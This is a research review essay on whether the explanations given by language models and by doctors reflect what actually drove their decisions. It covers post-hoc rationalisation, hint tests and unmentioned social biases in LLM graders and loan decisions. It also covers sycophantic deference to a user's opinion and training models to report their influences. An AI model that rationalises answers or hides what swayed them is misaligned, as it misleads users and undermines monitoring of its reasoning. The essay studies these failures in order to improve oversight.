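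Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to two opposite questions about the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, it reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and correctly answered no. Asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it argued that places on different continents are not south of one another in any meaningful sense, and answered no again. Each argument reads as a sincere attempt at the question, but the model compared hemispheres only when doing so led to "no".

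In other cases, models changed the facts, for example by giving the same film two release dates. Arcuschin and colleagues call this implicit post-hoc rationalisation. They counted a pair of questions only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points over 10 responses to each.
- The model leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 percentage points across similar questions.
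- The version it did worse on was the one where that lean pointed to the wrong answer.

Out of 4,834 pairs, GPT-4o-mini met these conditions on 13.5%, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on two pairs (0.04%). These percentages are not comparable with the acknowledgement rates from hint tests, because they are shares of all questions, most of which probably gave the model no reason to rationalise. A model could therefore score very low here and still leave every bias it had out of its explanations.

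The lean towards "no" may also have arisen during the reasoning rather than before it. Changing the order of a question may change which facts the model recalls, and the model may then reason faithfully from those facts to a different answer. Arcuschin and colleagues consider this but think rationalisation is more likely. They point out that models often kept their facts the same for one version of a question and altered them for the other, and that the lean was partly detectable in the models' internal activity before they began to reason.

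The same method of comparing paired cases works for decisions about people. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) built a system that searches for biases nobody has thought of in advance. A language model reads about 30 applications and proposes factors that might affect the decision. The system then runs counterfactual tests on each factor and checks whether the explanations cite it as a reason. The researchers used it to test seven models on hiring, loan and university admissions decisions.

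Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing the ratio of debt to income, and approved the other, saying the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Norton and colleagues saw something very similar in people who ranked education or experience first depending on which candidate had it. Overall, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision had flipped.

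The 12.4% figure probably understates how often the model cited religion when religion changed its decision. The reported effect and its statistical significance imply that about 350 of the 2,500 decisions flipped, roughly 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against. If the 130 were random, about 130 of the 220 probably were too, leaving about 90 that religion caused. The model could therefore have cited religion in almost half of those 90.

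The other effects in hiring were similarly small. Several models favoured women or applicants with names associated with Black Americans by about 3 to 5 points without mentioning it. The system reports a factor only if models cite it in at most 30% of the flipped decisions, so its results can show that unmentioned biases exist but not what share of biases go unmentioned. Arcuschin and colleagues also use "bias" for any systematic effect, including the effect of speaking Spanish, which could be a legitimate advantage in some jobs.

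### Models that grade text

Developers often use a language model, called a "judge", to grade the work of other models. The judge reads two texts, picks the better one and gives a reason.

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, added invented labels to 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. For example, they might date the first answer to 1950 and the second to 2025. They then swapped the labels without changing the texts. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labelled 2025, and 42% when it was labelled 1950. It also preferred texts labelled as written by humans to those labelled as written by a language model. Neither GPT-4o nor Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned a label in any of its reasons.

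A larger study followed with six graders and more labels, including the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. These are the results of Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, for two kinds of label on the short stories:

| Grader | Shift towards "2025" over "1950" (points) | Reasons that mention the date | Shift towards "educated" over "uneducated" (points) | Reasons that mention education |
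|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |

The labels were plainly irrelevant to the task, which was to judge the quality of the texts. A grader unsure of the facts might reasonably suspect that a factual answer written in 1950 is out of date, but it is harder to see why a story would be worse because it is old.

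Two of the graders mentioned the labels more often when explaining their verdicts on the factual answers. Qwen3-235B mentioned the date in 57% of its reasons and the author's education in 76%, while the figures for Gemma 3 27B were 46% and 58%. These percentages cover every verdict, including the many that the label didn't change, so they aren't acknowledgement rates in Young's sense. For example, Qwen3-235B mentioned the ethnicity labels in 46% of its reasons for the factual answers, although they shifted its verdicts by only 3 points. The reasons given for the stories, by contrast, left out labels that had a large effect.

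The format, which required a verdict followed by a brief reason, is probably part of why the graders didn't mention the labels more often. They might have done so if they had written out their thinking first. All six graders are also older models.

### Naming a bias afterwards

At the other extreme, a model can readily accuse itself of bias. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three short exam answers about happiness and asked them to match each one to its author: a 17-year-old boy, a 28-year-old woman or a 45-year-old man. Lee had chosen the answers to defy stereotypes. The teenager wrote formally and cautiously, while the 45-year-old wrote about hockey tickets. After each attempt, Lee told the model who had written each answer and asked what had led it to its choices.

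| Model | Correct matches | Average stated confidence | Later explanations that mention stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 18 of 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 10 of 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 16 of 114 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 5 of 113 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 2 of 114 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 68 of 114 |

DeepSeek V4 named stereotyping far more often than any other model. It was also the most confident and the least accurate, on questions where random guessing would have been right a third of the time. Having more mistakes to explain can't be the whole reason it named stereotyping so often, because GPT-4o and Grok 4.5 did almost as badly and hardly ever mentioned stereotypes.

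DeepSeek V4's explanations may well have been right. It attributed the teenager's answer to an adult in 90% of attempts, which looks like the effect of a stereotype. But it knew the correct ages by the time it explained itself, and anyone who compared its guesses with those ages could have made the same diagnosis. The results are therefore a reason not to treat fluent self-criticism as a sign of good judgement, but they don't show that the self-criticism was false. Lee used only three texts and counted a word stem, so the pattern may not hold more widely.

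### When the answer comes before the reasons

If a model settles on an answer before writing its chain of thought, the reasoning it then writes may be an attempt to justify that answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, tested for early answers with linear probes, which are simple statistical models that predict something from a model's activations. They found evidence that models trained to follow instructions often determine their answer before they write any reasoning.

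Zaman and Srivastava looked for traces of hints in chains of thought that never mentioned them. They used the logit lens, which translates a model's activity at an intermediate layer into the words it would favour. Words from the hint, such as "professor", often appeared in the lens's output where the model was about to state its answer, where it changed direction with a word like "however", and at the start of numbered steps. They suggest that the hint may shape the argument from the beginning so that it leads to the hinted answer.

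Both findings are consistent with a model working backwards from a conclusion, but neither proves it. A doctor may recognise an illness at a glance and then list the symptoms that led to the diagnosis, and the list would be accurate even though the diagnosis came first. Likewise, an explanation that a model gives after reaching an early answer would be unfaithful only if the reasons it listed played no part in that answer.

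### Does leaving out a hint make an explanation unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava make the strongest challenge to these results. In their own hint tests, at least 80% of the chains of thought from three small models did not mention the hint that had changed the answer. But they argue that many of these chains of thought were incomplete rather than unfaithful, and they offer three kinds of evidence.

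The first comes from other tests of faithfulness. They took chains of thought that didn't mention the hint and replaced them with three dots. This often changed the answer, in up to 60% of cases for one model. They also altered models to forget a single step of the reasoning, which changed at least half of the testable answers for one of the three models. The models were therefore using reasoning that the hint test had marked as unfaithful.

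They also measured how much the hint affected the answer directly and how much it did so through the chain of thought. To measure the direct effect, they gave the model the question with the hint and the chain of thought it had written without the hint. To measure the indirect effect, they gave it the original question and the chain of thought it had written with the hint. With the professor hint, this second combination raised the probability of the hinted answer for every small model and task, even though the chain of thought never mentioned the professor. When the hint was in the question's metadata, most of its effect was direct.

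This is good evidence that the chains of thought affected the model's answers. They are less useful for detecting bias, because they moved the model towards the hinted answer without revealing the hint.

Their third piece of evidence uses a measure called faithful@k, the probability that at least one of k explanations mentions the hint. They reason that if models omit the hint only because a short text can't include everything, some of the other attempts should mention it. They generated 128 responses to each question and kept those that gave the hinted answer. With the professor hint, the probability for Gemma 3 4B rose to nearly 90% at 16 attempts, while the other two small models stayed below 50%. Extra attempts made little difference for hints in metadata or visual markings.

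A defender of the hint test can reply that users normally see one explanation, not the best of 16. If a model mentioned the professor in 13% of its responses to every question, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. A model could therefore get the high score while leaving the professor out of 87% of its responses.

Anticipating the charge of cherry-picking, Zaman and Srivastava argue that if mentions were just occasional luck, the score should grow similarly for every kind of hint, but it stays nearly flat for some. However, luck could also produce a nearly flat score if some hints are mentioned very rarely. At a rate of 0.5% per response, the score would still be below 8% after 16 attempts, which would look flat on a graph.

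Their method of detecting mentions is another weakness, as they acknowledge. The model they used agreed with human labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Their findings held when they repeated the three-dots and forgetting tests on texts that contained no words from the hint. False alarms are a bigger problem for faithful@k, because just one in 16 explanations counts as a success.

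The best defense of the hint test is that the omitted factor is usually the one that decided the answer, since the test considers only answers that changed to match the hint. When the hint is a professor's suggested answer, mentioning it would take one sentence, and Chen and colleagues found that explanations that omitted hints were longer on average than those that mentioned them.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that omitting a hint doesn't make the rest of the explanation worthless. They describe the hint test as a useful measure of whether a model reports a known influence. This is a narrower question than faithfulness, but it is the most important one for someone checking for bias.

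The two camps also agree on much of the remedy. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), the paper that Zaman and Srivastava were answering, called for checking explanations against causal experiments. Zaman and Srivastava ran an experiment of that kind when they mixed questions and chains of thought. In the 2026 version, Barez and colleagues add that anyone who presents a chain of thought as an explanation should also report how they tested its faithfulness. They still recommend using chains of thought to monitor models.

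## Can language models learn to report what drives their decisions?

An explanation that omits a hint may still reveal a good deal about how a model decides. Mayne and colleagues tested how much the explanations of 18 models helped observers predict those models' decisions. They drew 1,000 pairs of similar cases from each of seven datasets, covering subjects such as heart disease, employees who might quit, and which pedestrians a self-driving car should spare. Five observers then predicted the model's decision on the second case in each pair, with and without its explanation of its decision on the first.

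On balance, the explanations removed between 11.0% and 36.5% of the observers' errors, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Averaged over the models, they removed 42.8% of errors on diabetes cases but only 6.0% on moral dilemmas.

Even good explanations can't make a model perfectly predictable if its answers are inconsistent. But an observer who always knew Gemma 3 27B's most likely answer would have had a gain of 91%, compared with only 35% from its explanations. Inconsistency therefore explains little of the shortfall. Some of the shortfall may also come from observers making poor use of good explanations.

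Any sensible argument for the same diagnosis might have helped the observers. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model that had given the same answer but came from another family.

| Model family | Gain from the model's own explanations | Gain from another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
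| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |

In every model family, a model's explanations of itself helped observers more than other models' explanations did, but the other models' explanations still achieved 88 to 95% of the gain. So most of what observers learned was reasoning that another model with the same answer would also have offered. Evidence of a bias peculiar to one model would have to come from the remaining 5 to 12%.

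Some explanations misled observers. In about 15% of cases for the smallest Qwen model, and 6 to 9% for the commercial models, every observer made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved, killing the men. Each model answered each question only once, so chance could explain some of these reversals, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma.

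When models predicted people's incomes, their explanations were more likely to mislead observers if the second case differed in education or occupation, but not if it differed in sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly struggled to describe how they used the relevant facts, rather than hiding a social bias. However, this doesn't show that models would disclose a racial bias if they had one, because a model that makes little use of race in predicting income has little to disclose about it.

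Models can also report, as numbers, how much weight they give each factor in a decision. *Worth the Weight* tested 436 people and several models on Cash and Oppenheimer's house-buying task. GPT-4o's reports were less accurate than people's, while those of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were at least as accurate. But if a model chooses homes as most people would, it can guess the weight it gives each factor from what most people want.

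### Reporting preferences that common sense can't predict

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, dealt with this problem by giving models random preferences. They invented 100 characters, each with a different kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, was shopping for a condo. For each character they drew five random weights between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to dislike high ceilings as to like them. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini (trained the finished models further) on 50 choices per character that followed these weights. The training data did not include the weights themselves.

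The researchers had the models make 50 new choices for each character and fitted weights to those choices. The fitted weights correlated with the random weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had largely learned the preferences. In separate conversations, where the models couldn't see their earlier choices, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute. These reports correlated with the fitted weights at 0.54 and 0.50. Reports from the original models, which had not learned the preferences, correlated with those weights at only 0.10 and −0.01.

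Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. They also tested the models on 100 new characters with no instilled preferences, so the models had to infer, for example, which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer.

| Model and preferences | Before training on correct reports | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, instilled | 0.54 | 0.74 |
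| GPT-4o-mini, instilled | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o, its own | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o-mini, its own | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The improvement in reporting preferences that nobody instilled is the most useful result, because developers don't choose most of what drives a model's decisions. It is also easier to explain without self-knowledge, since the models' ideas about Jean Valjean's tastes presumably come from common sense, which another model could use too.

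The training may also have taught the models how to use the scale. Suppose a model avoids expensive condos, so the fitted weight for price is −80. It might at first report a weight of 80, to mean that price matters a lot. Examples of correct reports would teach it to add the minus sign, which would improve the correlation without improving the model's self-knowledge.

### Acting on a preference before being able to report it

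Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the first part of this experiment with open models and tracked them during training. They trained the models only on choices, not on reports. At step 1,000, the choices of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model already had a correlation of 0.82 with the instilled preferences, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. By step 3,000, the first correlation had risen slightly to 0.92, and the second had risen to 0.83.

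Before any of this training, the model's reports were moderately accurate, probably because common sense guided both its choices and its reports. Training then gave it arbitrary preferences, and for a while it acted on them but couldn't describe them. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to make the right choices about as well but never recovered accurate reports. Two of these models' reports became worse than uninformative, and the researchers can't explain why.

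Atkinson and colleagues think that where a model stores its preferences affects how well it can report them. By step 3,000, the 32-billion-parameter model was storing its preferences five or six layers earlier than at step 1,000. This may have made them available early enough for the parts of the model that put information into words to use them. In support of this, training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers of a 40-layer, 14-billion-parameter model that had failed to report accurately made its reports much better.

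The delay may not be general. A Gemma model of similar size learned to report accurately without it, and the Qwen model's reports didn't collapse in the same way when it could reason before answering. Still, asking a freshly trained model about its preferences may miss a new bias that the model already acts on but can't yet describe.

### Rewarding explanations that admit an influence

Plunkett and colleagues could train on correct reports because they had chosen the weights. For ordinary decisions, nobody has a correct explanation to train on, so methods from 2026 use counterfactual tests to decide which explanations to reward.

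Cheah and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, by rewarding explanations that mentioned an inserted word or hint if it changed the answer and omitted it if it didn't. The correlation between an insertion's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen3 with inserted words, and to 0.66 and 0.61 with hints about what someone, such as a teacher, believed.

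They also trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed their answer. The models became fairly good at this, but when explaining their decisions they still left out the word's influence, and often said it hadn't affected them. A model's failure to mention a bias unprompted is therefore weak evidence that it couldn't identify the bias if asked directly.

Even with a correlation of 0.66, explanations could contain many false admissions in practice. Cheah and colleagues balanced their data so that half of the insertions changed the answer. If mistakes were equally common in both halves, this correlation would mean that explanations were right 83% of the time. But most details in a real prompt don't change the answer. If 50 of 1,000 details did, a model this accurate would correctly mention about 42 of them and wrongly mention about 160 others, so about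 four in five of its admissions would be false.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a chain of thought if it helps an observer predict how the model would answer a changed question. In their main setting, the change removes a cue from the original question, such as a professor's opinion. When the observer predicts wrongly, the model rewrites the chain of thought to state the cue's influence, up to ten times, until the observer predicts correctly. Training then makes the successful rewrite more likely and the original chain of thought less likely.

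For GPT-OSS-120B on a set of logic problems, the observer caught 87% of influenced answers, up from 12%, while false alarms stayed below 3%. The method also worked on kinds of cue that were absent from training. Telling a model how the researchers would test its reasoning helped too, but training beat the best such prompt by 25 points on a score that combines catches and false alarms.

The training rewards models for admitting that they followed a cue, not for resisting it. In one example, a woman ate the last donut, which her husband had said he was saving, and the user suggests that this wasn't wrong. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B reasoned that eating the donut was a minor matter and agreed with the user. After training, it reasoned that most people would consider it wrong, wrote that it would adjust its response to match the user's view, and agreed with the user again.

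The new text is much more useful to a reader, but it may not describe how the model reached its answer before training. The model writes a chain of thought before answering, so training can make the text faithful by changing the reasoning to fit it. The model now works out an independent answer in its chain of thought and then openly defers to the user. This helps someone monitoring the model, but it isn't evidence that the model learned to observe a hidden process.

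The method worked poorly for cues against an option, such as a comment marking an answer as incorrect. The combined score for Qwen3-235B rose from 34% to 72% for cues that favoured an option, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one. Hase and Potts connect this with language models' known trouble with negation. If the weakness extends beyond negation, it would matter for social biases, which often count against someone.

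### When training changes the behaviour being explained

Training a model to explain its decisions can also change those decisions. Cheah and colleagues used the original model to label which insertions mattered, and did not recalculate these labels for the trained model. They acknowledge that some of their improvement may come from the trained model's decisions shifting towards the labels.

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) studied this drift. They trained Qwen3-8B to report how its answer would change without a particular cue, using correct answers about the original model. A penalty kept its ordinary behaviour close to the original's, but some drift remained. They asked whether the trained model would describe the original behaviour it had been trained to report or its own current behaviour.

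When the model's current behaviour differed from its old behaviour, its explanations matched the current behaviour 79% of the time for exam questions with hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for decisions to refuse a request. Without the penalty, the model's behaviour drifted further and its explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

The researchers also replaced the training answers with answers about a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, which matched the originals only 53% of the time. The trained Qwen model still described itself better than it described Llama. Its accuracy was 69%, compared with 88% when trained on answers about itself.

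In another experiment, Guo and colleagues taught the model to answer nonsense questions while training it to explain its answers to real ones. It then correctly described how a hint affected its answers to the nonsense questions 90.5% of the time, although its training included no explanations for them. This is better evidence of self-knowledge than high accuracy alone, because the model wasn't just repeating descriptions from its training. But each model learned to explain its answers on only one kind of task, with one kind of cue.

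### Does an accurate report require introspection?

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that their models introspected. Fine-tuning on Macbeth's choices may have taught a model to choose condos with low ceilings and, separately, to say that Macbeth dislikes high ones. The report would then be accurate without depending on the process behind the choice, so it could stay the same even if later training changed the choices.

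Language models can learn to report a signal inside them without relying on that signal, which researchers call a causal bypass. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) shows that ordinary fine-tuning can produce this behavior. Altering the signal during training reduced it, presumably because the bypass then gave wrong answers.

Atkinson and colleagues therefore separate faithfulness from grounding. A report is grounded if it arises from the process it describes. They call a model whose reports are accurate but ungrounded a "correct confabulator". They looked for grounding by comparing 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair made good choices, but only one reported its preferences accurately. They estimated how much each added component contributed to choosing and to reporting, then measured how similar the two patterns were. The average similarity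 was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others.

This suggests that models that report accurately use more of the same machinery for both tasks, but the two groups overlapped, so the test can't reliably classify a single model. Guo and colleagues found a similar link by transferring internal activity from one prompt to another. Transfers that changed the model's answer tended to change its explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty.

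Even a grounded report may contain nothing that an outsider couldn't work out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, describes the privileged access hypothesis, the idea that a model stores information about its own computation and can learn to put it into words. The evidence is mixed. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that a model trained to explain itself did so better than other models trained to explain it, even when those models were more capable. *Can LLMs Introspect?* argues that this advantage follows from the models' design, because a model already works with its own internal representations, while an outsider first has to learn to translate them. This is a good objection to calling the ability introspection in the psychological sense, but it matters less to someone who only wants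 the most accurate explanation available.

The two models that Karvonen and colleagues trained showed no such advantage, although earlier work with the same two models had found one for planted hints. The researchers are unsure why the results differ. The advantage may be fragile, or it may appear only after a model has learned what an outsider could learn from the examples, which takes longer when the behaviours are more varied.

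The advantage that Mayne and colleagues found could have more than one cause, because their outside explainers had no information about the model's other decisions. A model that tends to emphasise cholesterol may do so both when it diagnoses and when it explains, without drawing on the process behind a particular diagnosis.

Models may also succeed at some of these tests by simulating themselves. To say whether a hint changed its answer, a model can work out what it would have answered without the hint and compare that with the answer it gave. Plunkett and colleagues regard self-simulation as a very limited kind of introspection, since it reveals what a model would do but not why. It could still expose a bias if someone thinks to ask about the right cue.

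### From planted cues to biases that nobody planted

Training on planted cues has so far carried over poorly to other kinds of influence. Hase and Potts improved their combined score by about 35 points for planted cues. When they trained on more general changes to a question, such as asking about "least" instead of "most", observers' accuracy improved by only about 2 points, and some of that came from the models' answers becoming more consistent. Training on either kind of change didn't help with the other. Cheah and colleagues found that a Llama model trained on inserted words became slightly better at admitting the influence of hints, with a correlation of 0.18, but training it on hints didn't help with inserted words. Qwen3 showed no transfer in either direction.

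Karvonen and colleagues had more success by starting with behaviour that nobody had planted. They used thousands of their investigations into odd responses to train models to answer yes or no when asked whether a given edit would change their behaviour. The models improved on new investigations, including some with prompts from a different source, and on planted hints, which they had never trained on. They did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that was given only the transcript.

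The researchers separately trained models to explain their behaviour in their own words. Such explanations would be more useful because they could reveal causes nobody had thought of. The table shows how often the trained models named a planted cue as the cause of their answer when it had changed the answer and when it hadn't.

| Model and cue | Yes-or-no question: cue mattered | Yes-or-no question: cue didn't matter | Own words: cue mattered | Own words: cue didn't matter |
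|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's moral opinion | 82% | 9% | 84% | 82% |
| Qwen3-8B, hint in an exam question | 83% | 53% | 59% | 58% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's moral opinion | 11% | 0% | 61% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, hint in an exam question | 45% | 1% | 70% | 29% |

Before training, the smaller model attributed its answer to the user's opinion in only 1% of its explanations. Training raised this to 84%, but the rate alone is misleading because the model had learned to cite the opinion almost regardless of whether it mattered. The larger model learned, to some extent, to distinguish cases where the opinion mattered from cases where it didn't.

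Before training, the models' explanations did not help observers in new investigations of behaviour that researchers had not planted. After training, the explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because the models confidently described causes that were often wrong. These results are much worse than those of Mayne and colleagues. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tasks may explain the difference, since their own cases came from long and varied conversations, while Mayne and colleagues used short cases with a few listed facts.

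None of these training experiments tested whether a model would report a social bias it had acquired on its own, such as the preference for loan applicants from minority religions that Arcuschin and colleagues found. For now, the results suggest that it is better to ask about suspected cues by name. But as Karvonen and colleagues point out, anyone who can name a cue and has access to the model can usually change the cue and see what happens, which is more reliable than asking. A model's own report would be most useful when that experiment is impossible or nobody suspects the cue, but its accuracy is also hardest to check in those cases.

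## Do explanations from clinicians and medical language models match their decisions?

Psychologists have compared doctors' explanations with their decisions since at least the 1980s, mostly through judgement analysis, which describes a doctor's habits over many cases. Researchers who study medical language models usually change an exam question and see whether the answer and the explanation change with it. These tests concern single answers, so their results are hard to compare directly with those for doctors.

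### How well doctors describe their own judgements

In *Clinical judgment in rheumatoid arthritis. II* (1983), Kirwan, Chaput de Saintonge and colleagues had two rheumatologists judge disease activity in real patients and in "paper patients" (written case descriptions). Models of each doctor's judgements explained over 94% of the variation with only three clinical variables. The two models differed markedly from each other and from what the doctors believed about their own behaviour.

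Two doctors are too few to generalise from, but a larger study also found that doctors were poor at describing how they made judgements. Kirwan, Chaput de Saintonge and colleagues (1986), in *Inability of rheumatologists to describe their true policies for assessing rheumatoid arthritis*, asked 89 British and Australian rheumatologists how much importance they attached to each clinical sign and laboratory test. The stated weights explained 39% of the variation in their judgements of disease severity in patients described on paper.

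Even a perfect self-description couldn't have explained all the variation in the doctors' judgements, because doctors don't always judge the same patient the same way. In Kirwan and Currey's *Clinical judgment in rheumatoid arthritis. IV*, seven rheumatologists judged identical paper patients twice, and the two sets of judgements correlated at 0.76. If the 89 doctors were equally consistent, a perfect description would have explained about 76% of the variation, so their own descriptions explained roughly half of what was possible. This is only a rough estimate, because the seven rheumatologists were judging whether patients had improved, not how ill they were.

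Harries (1995), in *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, found a similar shortfall among British general practitioners (GPs). The GPs read about hypothetical patients, each described by 13 cues, said how likely they were to prescribe a drug, and then rated how much each cue had influenced them.

| Prescribing task | Doctors | Average correlation of stated and fitted weights | Variation explained by stated weights | Variation explained by fitted weights |
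|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs to lower cholesterol | 33 | 0.66 | 21% | 42% |
| Drugs to prevent migraine | 34 | 0.69 | 36% | 64% |
| Hormone replacement therapy | 12 | 0.67 | 27% | 47% |

The correlations look respectable, but they hide a consistent error. Doctors' decisions showed a statistically significant influence from only four of the 13 cues on average, and doctors claimed to have used many more. These are some of the results for cholesterol drugs:

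| Cue | Doctors who said it had influenced them (of 33) | Doctors whose decisions showed a significant influence |
|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol level | 33 | 31 |
| High blood pressure | 31 | 8 |
| Diabetes | 30 | 22 |
| Family history of heart disease | 30 | 7 |
| Smoking | 29 | 14 |
| Gender | 24 | 5 |

Low statistical power probably explains some of the gap. With 13 cues and about 100 cases, a cue needed a standardised weight of about 0.15 to count as significant, so smaller influences would have gone undetected. For comparison, cholesterol's weight averaged 0.38. But doctors also gave high ratings to cues that had no detectable effect. On average, they rated about 2.5 more cues above five out of ten than had a significant influence on their decisions about cholesterol drugs. Harries considered and rejected the possibility that the linear models had created the pattern.

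Doctors mostly erred by overstating how much a cue mattered. Cues that they rated low usually had little effect on their decisions, but those they rated high could have a large effect or almost none. In the terms used earlier, the doctors' accounts were often unsound but fairly complete. This is encouraging for anyone checking for bias, because a doctor's denial that something mattered was more reliable than a claim that it did.

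However, doctors could admit to using nearly all of these cues without embarrassment. The closest to an exception was the patient's gender in the migraine task. Of the 34 doctors, 32 said that gender hadn't influenced them, but the decisions of four showed a statistically significant preference for prescribing to men. Chance alone would produce one or two such results, and there can be medical reasons to treat women differently, such as a possible pregnancy. This is only weak evidence that doctors overlook influences they wouldn't expect, but their accuracy about cholesterol gives no reason to think they would notice them.

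### Why doctors claim to use more than they do

Harries, Evans and Dennis (2000), in *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, tested whether doctors confuse looking at information with using it. Thirty GPs made prescribing decisions on a computer that showed only the cues they asked to see. The cues they selected closely matched the ones they had rated as influential, but not the ones that had swayed their decisions. The researchers suggest that doctors know how much attention they pay to each cue, and report that when asked how much it influenced them.

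This fits Ericsson and Simon's view that people can report what they paid attention to. A doctor who checks every patient's blood pressure will truthfully remember having considered it, even if it hardly ever changed the prescription. The doctor could then faithfully say that they considered a patient's blood pressure, but not that it was the reason for the prescription.

Harries also found support for another explanation, that doctors have an idea of good practice that guides both what they look up and what they say. If so, their descriptions should resemble each other more than their decisions do. For cholesterol drugs, agreement between doctors was 0.62 when predicted from their stated weights and 0.46 when predicted from their fitted weights, where 1 is perfect agreement. There was a similar gap for hormone replacement therapy (0.63 and 0.53), but none for migraine.

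Training teaches doctors what to look at as well as what to say. Either would lead a doctor to give a textbook answer when asked to explain a decision, so the two are difficult to tell apart.

In the recognition test described earlier, GPs had only modest success in picking their own fitted weights from a set of bar charts. Harries, Evans and Dennis found that the doctors were no better at identifying charts of the weights they had stated themselves. The difficulty of reading the charts, or the months that had passed, may therefore explain the modest result as much as poor self-knowledge does.

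Doctors also vary in how much weight they actually give to each cue. In *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability* (2018), Dwyer, MacNeela and colleagues sent 28 Irish GPs 34 versions of the same patient, a 45-year-old factory worker with back pain, varying five cues that included current pain, mobility and sleep. Half the GPs gave the most weight to pain when judging how severe the case was. One put 98% of the weight on pain, while another put 90% on mobility. The researchers didn't ask for explanations, so we can't tell from the study how well the GPs knew their own methods. But their weights differed so much that a single textbook explanation couldn't have been faithful for all of them.

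### Diagnostic suggestions and neutral evidence

Doctors may also misjudge how strongly a piece of information supports their diagnosis. In *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues (2022) gave 248 family doctors in England two written cases each, one of chest pain and one of constipation. The doctors gave an initial diagnosis and could then ask for up to seven more pieces of information, such as the patient's family history, which the researchers had designed to be neutral. The doctors rated how strongly each piece supported their initial diagnosis, from 0 to 10.

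In the second case, the doctors also saw a list of 12 possible diagnoses before they asked for more information. They rated the information as more supportive of their initial diagnosis with the list than without it (5.8 on average, compared with 5.5). The researchers had expected the list to make the doctors doubt their first idea and judge the evidence more cautiously.

One possible reason is that the list usually included the doctor's own diagnosis, which may have felt like confirmation. To test this, Kourtidis and colleagues gave a new group of doctors the same list without the most likely diagnosis. These doctors changed their minds about twice as often as those who had seen the full list (19% vs. 9%), which supports the idea. But they changed their minds no more often than doctors who had seen no list, and their ratings of the evidence didn't differ significantly from those of either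 group.

The effect of the list on ratings is therefore small and uncertain. Since the list always came with the second case, practice or fatigue could also have contributed. The doctors' initial certainty mattered much more. For each additional point of certainty on a ten-point scale, doctors saw about half a point more support in the same neutral information.

Some of the information wasn't entirely neutral, so not all of this is bias. Without a list, doctors rated the constipation findings at 7.3 when the case suggested irritable bowel syndrome and 3.2 when it suggested bowel cancer. One of the findings may have been the absence of blood in the stool, which fits irritable bowel syndrome better.

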